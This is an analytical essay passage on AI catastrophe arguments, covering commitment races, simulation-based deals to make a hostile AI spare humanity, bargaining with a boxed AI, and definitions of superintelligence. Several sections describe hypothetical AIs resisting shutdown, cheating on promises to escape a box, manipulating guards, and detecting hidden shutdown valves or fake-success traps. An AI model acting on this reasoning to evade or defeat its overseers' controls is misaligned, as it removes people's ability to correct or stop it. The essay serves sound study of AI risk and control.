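Both sides therefore want to commit first. In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) calls agents that choose purely by expected consequences both bullies and cowards. They make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to any credible threat themselves unless they are worried about their reputation. Whichever agent commits first can control what the other does.

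Which side committed "first" depends on what each knew about the other when it committed, not on which acted earlier. If the system fixed its policy before it considered Rosa, throwing away her steering wheel has no effect on it, even if she did so years before that.

Two agents can also commit without knowing about each other and end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve, early in their development, to punish anyone who bullies them. Their ideas of a fair bargain differ slightly, so each regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying. When they meet many years later, neither can back down from a war.

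Kokotajlo argues that even a very intelligent agent could make such a stupid commitment, because the pressure is to commit early, before it has had time to think and when it may not yet be very wise. People seldom ruin themselves over threats, but he argues that people find it hard to bind themselves, while an AI could do it by changing its code. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, but fortunately couldn't commit to it.

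He isn't certain that the problem is serious. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) takes the view in its title. According to the 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, an AI that can make credible commitments could promise to cooperate with anyone who has made the same promise, but two such AIs could also lock in incompatible demands.

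In a game of chicken against a superintelligence, a person has one odd advantage. A commitment not to swerve influences only an opponent who can see it, and the system can see the person's commitments much better than she can see its own. If she can't tell that the system has committed, its commitment won't make her swerve. But the system won't swerve either, so if she keeps going, they crash.

Whether she should risk this depends on how bad the crash is. Let c be the chance that the system has already committed to going straight. If Rosa commits too, she can expect 4(1 − c). She gets 1 if she swerves, because even an uncommitted system will predict that and go straight. With the table's payoffs, committing is better as long as c is below 75 per cent. If she loses 1,000 points in a crash instead of scoring 0, c has to be below 0.3 per cent. People who tried this against a system able to destroy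 them would face something like the second case.

### Nelson's promise

In 2007, Rolf Nelson tried to win such a race against a hostile AI that didn't exist yet. His proposal turns the trick in the Arbital exchange against the AI. Nelson asks us to imagine that in 2040 people accidentally create an AI whose only goal is to calculate some number, C, to 400 decimal places. The AI is about to turn the whole Earth into computers to do this, which will kill everybody.

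In 2007, Nelson publicly promises that if people build a friendly AI instead of a hostile one, he will ask it to create a copy of the hostile AI, with the same goal of calculating a number, C, and the same evidence about the world. If the copy decides to destroy humanity, he will switch it off before it can calculate C. If it spares humanity, he will let it finish. The real hostile AI will have read the promise on the internet and can't be sure that it isn't the copy, so it may spare people in order to get its number.

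The goal in this example is convenient because C is the same number whether the AI calculates it inside a simulation or outside, so the copy can fully achieve its goal. An AI whose goal was to have real paperclips would have no reason to value simulated ones.

Nelson offered a second version, in which he would ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best and then act as though he had made it. The superintelligence would work out the promise, and Nelson would only have to say in advance that he would go along with it.

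The philosopher Adam Elga had already discussed a similar threat against a human villain, Dr. Evil. According to *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), a page of Nelson's blog, Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should let the threat deter him, but was "not entirely comfortable" with that conclusion. The page also lists ways in which an AI could be immune to such a threat. It might destroy the world before it considered that it could be a copy, or its programmers might have built in the belief that its world is real. It might create very many copies of itself. Or it might have a goal of never letting anyone manipulate it, even when giving in would serve its other goals. Nelson thought the idea was unlikely to succeed but still worth trying.

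Another objection is that the AI could alter itself, before learning anything about the outside world, so that promises like Nelson's have no effect on it. A faithful copy would have made the same alteration, so Nelson would find that his threat had been useless from the start.

Whether the alteration is a good idea for the AI depends on how likely it thinks it is to be a copy. Suppose it has a 99 per cent chance of calculating C if it is real and takes over the Earth, and an 80 per cent chance if it cooperates, real or not. If it ignores the threat, its overall chance is 99 per cent multiplied by the probability that it is real. That is better than 80 per cent if it thinks the probability that it is a copy is below about 19 per cent.

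This assumes that Nelson would carry out his threat even against an AI that had made itself immune to it. If he would drop the plan once he saw that it didn't work, the AI has no reason to worry about it. So they are playing Chicken. Nelson needs to be someone who would go ahead even if the AI ignores him, and the AI needs to be something that ignores him even if he would go ahead.

### Soares on bargaining with something you can't read

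Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thinks people would not gain an advantage over an AI by threatening it. He defines a threat as a commitment to harm the AI to get it to do what you want, even though harming it also leaves you worse off. An AI that gave in to threats would attract more of them, so he expects a rational one to refuse. The only people with any chance of swaying it would be those who would carry out the threat even knowing it would achieve nothing, which rules out people who threaten an AI because it might work.

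Soares is equally doubtful about bargains based on cooperation. Some theories of rational choice recommend cooperating with an agent whose decisions depend on your own, and some people hope that an AI following such a theory would leave humanity a share of the universe. He replies that it would cooperate only when doing so advanced its goals.

Suppose people have an AI locked in a box and offer to release it in return for half the universe. They study its code, decide there is a 50 per cent chance it will keep its word, and let it out, because an expected quarter of the universe is better than they would get from the next AI. An AI that intended to cheat would look the same to them, so it would also get out, and it would end up with twice as much as an honest one. An AI gains by being honest only if the decision to release it depends on whether that particular AI would keep its promise. The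 AI's ability to predict the people isn't enough for this, because they would have to be able to predict the AI.

The bargain requires people to understand the system, whereas Rosa gained her advantage in Chicken because the system understood her. Soares points out that anyone who understood an AI well enough to make the bargain could probably build a friendly one instead. He also expects a real superintelligence to outmaneuver its captors long before any of this mattered.

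People also couldn't make giving worthwhile for the AI by rewarding it out of what it gave them. If it handed over half the universe and they used 1 per cent of the universe to reward it, it would end up with 51 per cent, when it could have kept everything by refusing.

### Matolcsi's answer

David Matolcsi accepts much of this but changes who provides the resources. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, posted in 2024, he supposes that humanity builds a friendly superintelligence and settles a large part of the universe. Humanity then uses a small part of its wealth to simulate many civilisations that are about to build powerful AI. If a hostile AI takes over one of the simulations and binds itself never to harm the people on its Earth, the simulators give it ten real planets.

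If people fail and a hostile AI takes over the real Earth, it can't rule out being in one of the simulations. If it spares people, it loses one planet in the real world but gains ten in a simulation. If p is the probability that it is in such a simulation, sparing them is worthwhile when 10p > 1 − p, or when p is more than 1/11 (about 9 per cent).

Because the planets are real, the offer should also appeal to an AI that wants paperclips. Matolcsi doesn't consider it a threat, since even a simulated AI that refuses would get a computer to run on. He asks for only one planet, so the simulators can easily offer more than the AI gives up.

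The AI may lose more than one planet by leaving people alone. It might want to use the whole Earth as a factory for its first spacecraft, so sparing people could delay it. As the universe expands, distant galaxies are constantly passing out of reach. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that a year's delay loses three of them, and he also allows for the possibility that aliens would take some territory first. He puts the total loss from a year's delay at no more than a hundred-millionth of what the AI could reach. He thinks enough people would be willing to offer a ten-millionth, which is again at least ten times the loss.

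In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Wei Dai, who has written extensively on decision theory, objected that nobody alive today can bind people who live after a superintelligence exists. He compared such a promise to a child telling his future self to spend all his money on comic books. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep a childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on toys. Another commenter pointed out that the AI won't know whether people will keep the promise either, and might put the chance at 50 per cent, which could be enough.

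Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, thought the AI could use the same strategy. An AI that expected to win in almost all cases could plan to run its own simulations, rewarding copies of itself for ignoring humanity. Its younger self would then be more likely to be in one of those simulations. Matolcsi answered that running the simulations takes few resources compared with providing the rewards. Some people would gladly give ten planets to save one Earth, but an AI that only wanted as many planets as possible wouldn't make that trade, so people would probably offer a larger reward than it would.

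Soares also replied, mainly doubting that the people who succeed would have enough resources to rescue those who fail. He imagined the successful people living in other branches of a quantum universe, where events had gone differently. If success were as unlikely as 75 fair coins all landing heads, or about 1 in 4 × 10²², they would have to trade everything they owned for a single star for the people who failed. They would also be competing with everyone else who wanted something from the AI. Matolcsi thought the odds of success were much better than that. Soares agreed that the odds would look much better if counted from fifty years ago, but said the survivors would then have far more doomed worlds to rescue.

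They agree that nobody is fooling the AI. Matolcsi admits in a footnote that he chose "bamboozle" partly because it sounded good, and that the plan involves no clever trick. The AI spares people because it understands the offer and concludes that accepting is in its interest. A future civilisation with its own superintelligence would run the simulations, provide the planets and check whether the AI has really bound itself. People today would contribute a published promise and whatever chance they have of becoming that civilisation.

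## How should arguments about AI catastrophe assign intelligence to each side?

Matolcsi's offer can work only on an AI clever enough to understand it. A hidden off switch can work only on an AI that fails to find the switch. Neither plan is absurd, but someone who relied on both would be making two different assumptions about the same machine. The phrase "smarter than humans" makes this easy to do, because it can mean any of the following:

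- better than people on average, across many tasks
- at least as good as people on every task
- free of errors that people can foresee, which is what Yudkowsky calls efficiency

### Better on average

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned the idea of being better on average into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). After comparing psychologists' definitions, they settled on intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment here is anything that gives the agent observations and rewards, such as a game, a maze or a job. The formula adds up the agent's results in all of them:

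Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about a billionth.

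Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. For example, most people expect 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to simplicity. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure K. Changing the language shifts K by a limited number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small, but even ten bits could change a weight about a thousandfold. Nobody can calculate K exactly for every environment, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score.

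Deep Blue, IBM's superhuman chess computer, scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence because it can only play chess. They rank it below a simple program that records which actions have led to rewards. That program would presumably lose to Deep Blue at chess every time, so a higher score doesn't guarantee a better result on any given task.

Greater intelligence doesn't guarantee a better result on any given occasion. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. You get the note if you say yes, and he keeps it if you say no. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player is saying yes, but this time the man will shoot anyone who does. A player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

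Some invented scores out of 100 show how a system can be far better on average and still worse at something important:

| Task | Person | System |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 40 | 95 |
| Writing software | 50 | 98 |
| Persuading strangers | 60 | 90 |
| Finding flaws in plans | 70 | 55 |
| **Average** | **55** | **84.5** |

The person is still the better choice for checking a plan. If the system's score on that task rose to 75, it would be better than the person at all four tasks, but people might still foresee some of its errors. Suppose it finds the flaws in 75 plans out of 100, and the 25 it gets wrong all depend on how people behave when they are tired on a night shift. A person who has noticed this knows when to distrust the system, even though she would find the flaws in only 70 of the plans herself.

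### Is there a single scale of intelligence?

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do. Nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla from least to most intelligent. Kelly expects AIs to exceed people in many dimensions, but doesn't expect any single AI to do everything better, because engineers always have to trade one strength against another. Machines as a class outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, he says, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

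*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) makes a similar case against measuring intelligence on a single scale. Someone could invent a formula that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another about equally plausible formula would give a very different number.

In the table, the choice of weights can change who scores higher overall. The person does if finding flaws counts for more than about three-quarters of the total and the other tasks share the rest equally. But if the system scored 75 at finding flaws, it would score higher overall whatever the weights were. We don't need a common scale to call a system smarter if it is better at everything, so Kelly's objection to ranking minds on a ladder doesn't rule out such a system.

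Trade-offs only limit what engineers can do with a given amount of resources, so Kelly's point about them doesn't rule out a system that is better than people at every task. A phone takes worse photographs than a good dedicated camera of the same year, yet it can be better than the cameras most people owned forty years earlier. Similarly, a general system with far more computing power than a brain could be badly designed for every task and still do all of them better than people. Kelly also wrote that he could find no measure on which AI was improving exponentially. METR's estimate of the length of task that the best public models can complete has since grown very quickly, though it measures performance on certain tasks, not general intelligence.

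Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as AI systems work differently from brains. That difference is a good reason to expect the systems' abilities to be uneven, but even the weakest of them could still reach the human level. Unfamiliar computer games looked like a lasting weakness until GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are more convincing when they warn against reading too much into a strange mistake. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Similarly, catching an AI in a ridiculous error doesn't show that it is harmless.

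### Pinker and Superman

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that "superintelligence" describes anything that could exist. He gave his reasons in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, an exchange published by Aaronson. It began with an objection from Aaronson's friend Sarah Constantin. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a number called *g*, for general intelligence. Pinker defends *g* as a valid statistic, and Constantin asked whether it might therefore measure something that still makes sense well beyond the highest human level.

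Pinker answered that *g* describes differences among people and explains almost nothing about how thinking works. He compared it to the overall score in a pentathlon. Good swimmers may also tend to be good fencers, but nobody can design a super-athlete by extending the scoring table. If very high intelligence test scores were enough, he said, superintelligence would have arrived in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could remember strings of digits far better than any person. He also compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone can imagine and would recognise, though no single kind of physiology produces flight, X-ray vision and great strength together.

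Aaronson replied that if we could recognise superintelligence, the remaining question is whether physics allows it. He suggested a machine that exceeds the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding by as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. Human brains had to fit through the birth canal and run on very little energy, and they didn't evolve to do number theory, so it would be surprising if they were close to the physical limit. On whether one machine would combine many powers, he imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic asking why one device would ever play music, keep a calendar and do difficult calculations, all of which computers now do.

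Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* compares intelligence to physical strength. Arms and legs have different muscles, but health, age and training affect them all, so people with strong arms usually have strong legs. More computing power and training data could similarly raise many of an AI's abilities at once. But a weightlifter can still have a bad knee, so the comparison gives a reason to expect abilities to rise together without ruling out that some will lag behind.

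Pinker's criticism works well against any argument that starts from an enormous IQ and concludes that the AI could do whatever the scenario requires. It is much weaker against arguments that name the abilities involved, such as breaking into computers or designing proteins, and give a reason to expect each one.

### Would it misread what people want?

Critics of AI risk often say its best-known stories are self-contradictory. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) discusses a machine meant to make people happy that decides to put them all on drips that keep them in bliss. He finds it inconsistent to call an AI intelligent enough to be unstoppable if it also believes that kindness might mean doing this to people violently against their will. Pinker has made a similar objection.

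Bill Hibbard made the same charge in 2006. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that learns to value happiness from pictures of smiling people and then fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky was assuming an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued that the AI may know what people want and not care, which has become the usual answer. Being able to work out how to be safe doesn't make an AI safe unless it also has a goal that leads it to use that ability. Programmers have to give it such a goal while they can still correct it.

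Suppose a landlord pays Rosa, the plumber, a bonus for every month without complaints. She understands that he wants quiet pipes, but she could also earn the bonus by giving the tenants the wrong phone number. In Yudkowsky's example, the network that recognises smiles determines what the AI pursues. The rest of the AI might easily tell a smiley face from a person, but that wouldn't matter if the network counted both as smiles.

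Loosemore thinks such an AI would have to follow what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Once it reached a conclusion, it could never consider that its reasoning had gone wrong, even if its engineers told it so. But an intelligent system would know that some of its concepts are vague, that its probabilities contain errors and that it has to cut its searches short. Loosemore therefore expects it to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to weigh many considerations at once. He points to about seven billion human minds as working examples of this design.

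This argument is strong for an AI whose goal is to do what its programmers meant. If they object to the drips, that is excellent evidence that it has made a mistake. But if its goal is only to produce as many smiles as possible, it can agree that the programmers never wanted this and that their instructions were badly written, and still find no error in its plan, because the drips do produce smiles. Loosemore's seven billion examples also include con artists, who understand what their victims want and act against it.

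The same difference explains a disagreement about whether the AI should check with people first. Yudkowsky warned that an AI built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that is supposed to consult the programmers before acting would rewire their brains before consulting them. An AI following a rule against acting without permission wouldn't. But the AI in Yudkowsky's example had the goal of satisfying the programmers, and rewiring their brains could be the most effective way to achieve it.

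Critics are right to object to a story in which the AI understands people well enough to manipulate them expertly but harms them because it has misunderstood their wishes. The storyteller can fix this by saying that the AI doesn't care about those wishes, but then has to explain how it came to want something else. Alternatively, the AI could be brilliant at engineering and poor at understanding people. It might then misread their wishes badly, but the storyteller could no longer rely on it to talk its way past human guards.

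Language models have made the first repair harder to take for granted. In the older examples, programmers had to define happiness for a machine that didn't yet understand people. A language model learns a lot about what people mean before it is trained to follow instructions, so its developers can try to make it act on that knowledge. Today's models usually carry out requests as people intend, which is evidence about their behaviour as well as their understanding. But it doesn't show that the same training would work on a system powerful enough to get away with disobeying.

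### Would it overlook a plan to stop it?

People who worry about AI similarly accuse those who hope to outwit it of assuming a superintelligence and then giving it a weakness that no superintelligence would have. For example, someone might suggest sending the AI a fake message saying that its takeover has succeeded, so that it reveals its intentions. Anyone who has read a few spy novels would suspect a trap, so an AI that can think of whatever people can think of would suspect one too. The accusation is right in this case because the plan works only if the AI misses that obvious possibility.

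The accusation fails when the plan would work even if the AI had thought of it. Rosa's quantum coin protects her in matching pennies however well the AI understands the trick. A sealed room that people never connect to the AI could keep a secret from it, provided the AI can't work out the secret from anything it knows.

Those making the accusation can also change their assumptions halfway through. A commenter on Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* accused its author, presumably Yudkowsky, of sometimes seeming to say that people should focus on extremely powerful agents, and at other times that most of the difficulties come from systems that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The commenter pointed out that the author often described problems as hard precisely because the AI couldn't yet predict people well enough.

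An AI could make foreseeable mistakes about its overseers this year and none next year. Anyone arguing that it could cause a disaster therefore has to specify whether it still makes such mistakes when the disaster begins. If it does, people might be able to exploit them.

### Danger without being better at everything

An AI doesn't need to be better than people at everything to be dangerous. A commenter on Arbital, probably Christiano, wrote that neither the safety problem nor a system's economic value seems to change in kind when the system becomes "smarter in every way" than people. According to the commenter, the main change at that point is that it becomes harder for people to do anything useful.

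The reply, apparently from Yudkowsky, claims that an AI that isn't efficient in any domain is irrelevant because it couldn't play superhuman chess. That seems too strong. According to the page above the comments, a person might sometimes find a better move than a modern chess program's, and KataGo is superhuman at Go despite its trouble with rings of stones.

Arbital's own list of dangerous abilities supports the commenter, because none of them requires an AI to notice everything that people notice. An AI might start resisting shutdown once it can make plans that combine different subjects and knows that it runs on a computer, that people can switch the computer off, and that this would interfere with its goals. An AI that could design proteins well enough to build molecular machines might have decisive power, whatever its other abilities.

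The page also describes AIs that find solutions people can't imagine. Someone from the eleventh century could study the blueprint of an air conditioner without realising that it would cool a room. This doesn't show that people would have nothing to contribute, though it is often taken to. Even without understanding the air conditioner, the same person might point out that an open window was letting the heat in.

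How much it helps people to outthink an AI on particular questions depends on how the contest works. Suppose an AI has five ways to take control, and people have an independent 90 per cent chance of blocking each one. They would block all five only 59 per cent of the time, and they could lose even after blocking four. But each way of taking control may involve many steps, and the AI could fail because people notice just one of them. If a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of going unnoticed, the whole plan goes unnoticed only about 60 per cent of the time.

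What each side starts with also matters. Arbital suggests that a superhuman Go program might beat the best human player even after giving away two stones, and that a sufficiently powerful AI might similarly defeat the world's armies with a protein synthesiser and a 72-hour head start. Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo when given two stones, though he also had much more time to think. His win shows why an argument should specify the head start as well as the intelligence, though it doesn't tell us how much of a head start an AI would need against an army.

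The commenter on Arbital added that assuming an AI is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier. An AI that predicts people at least as well as an average graduate won't make mistakes about its overseers that an average graduate could foresee. An AI with superhuman engineering skills and a poor understanding of people could make many such mistakes while using very powerful tools. If humans could outthink such an AI about people, that would be a warning as well as an advantage.

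### Would an AI keep people for their ideas?

An AI might seem to have a reason to keep people alive if they can still think of things it misses. Kelly best supports this hope, although he was arguing about something else. He expects cost to limit how closely machines imitate human thought. The closer the hardware comes to human brain tissue, he says, the more cost-efficient it becomes to "just make a human". If copying a person's thinking requires a great deal of biological detail, an AI could take far longer to find a rare idea by simulating people than eight billion living people would take to think of it.

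But the AI would need very few of those people. The one-in-ten-million idea from the earlier example would very probably turn up within thirty million hours of thought, and ten thousand people working 2,000 hours a year could do that much thinking in eighteen months. The AI would have reason to keep more people if the idea depended on unusual experiences, because ten thousand people in a laboratory would soon have much the same experiences. Even then, it would want their lives to be varied, but not necessarily to go well.

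The AI would also have to sort through people's suggestions. In the earlier example of 10,000 questions, the person was right in only one disagreement in twelve, so the AI would have to check an average of twelve disagreements for each mistake it corrected. That would be worthwhile if the benefit of one correction outweighed the effort of twelve checks. It would take much less work if people could recognise the kinds of questions on which they did better.

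Keeping people uses land and energy. Trade can benefit two parties who each control their own resources, even when one is better at everything. But an AI that could take everything would compare what a person produces with what else it could make from the resources that support them. It might get different ideas from other AI systems or from experiments. A person who can think of something the AI has missed might also think of a way to stop it, and the AI could easily decide that a new theorem every few years wasn't worth that risk.

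This hope depends on the AI needing ideas that it can get more easily from living people than from anywhere else, and being confident it can control those people. An argument for keeping all eight billion people alive and free would need another reason.

### Checking an argument

Suppose an AI runs in a data centre, and its operators worry that it could persuade any guard to connect it to the internet. Rosa has fitted the cooling pipes with a hidden valve. If she closes it, the computers overheat and shut down. Her employer argues that the AI will never think of this.

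An argument about AI catastrophe has to keep each side's abilities the same throughout. If the AI understands people well enough to persuade any guard, it can probably guess that nervous people have installed an emergency shutdown valve. Its employer should therefore assume that it suspects something and ask whether the valve would still work. Similarly, the argument shouldn't assume that the guards are careless and believe whatever the AI tells them, then rely on those same guards to keep the valve secret. Any trustworthy AI systems that help the employer look for weaknesses count as part of the human side.

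The employer should also estimate how much work the AI would need to do to find the valve, and what people lose by hiding it. The AI might have to simulate thousands of possible plumbers to guess where one of them would hide the valve, or it might only have to look for an odd drop in water pressure. If a pressure log reveals the location, the valve isn't protected, however much computation it would take to simulate Rosa. Hiding the valve also means that fewer people can know where it is and test whether it works.

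Most importantly, the employer needs a specific reason why the AI wouldn't find the valve, for example that Rosa paid cash for it, told one colleague, and fitted it where there are no sensors. Unlike "It won't think of it," this explanation identifies information that the AI lacks. It also shows when the plan would stop working, such as when someone installs a new pressure gauge or the AI gets a chance to question Rosa.
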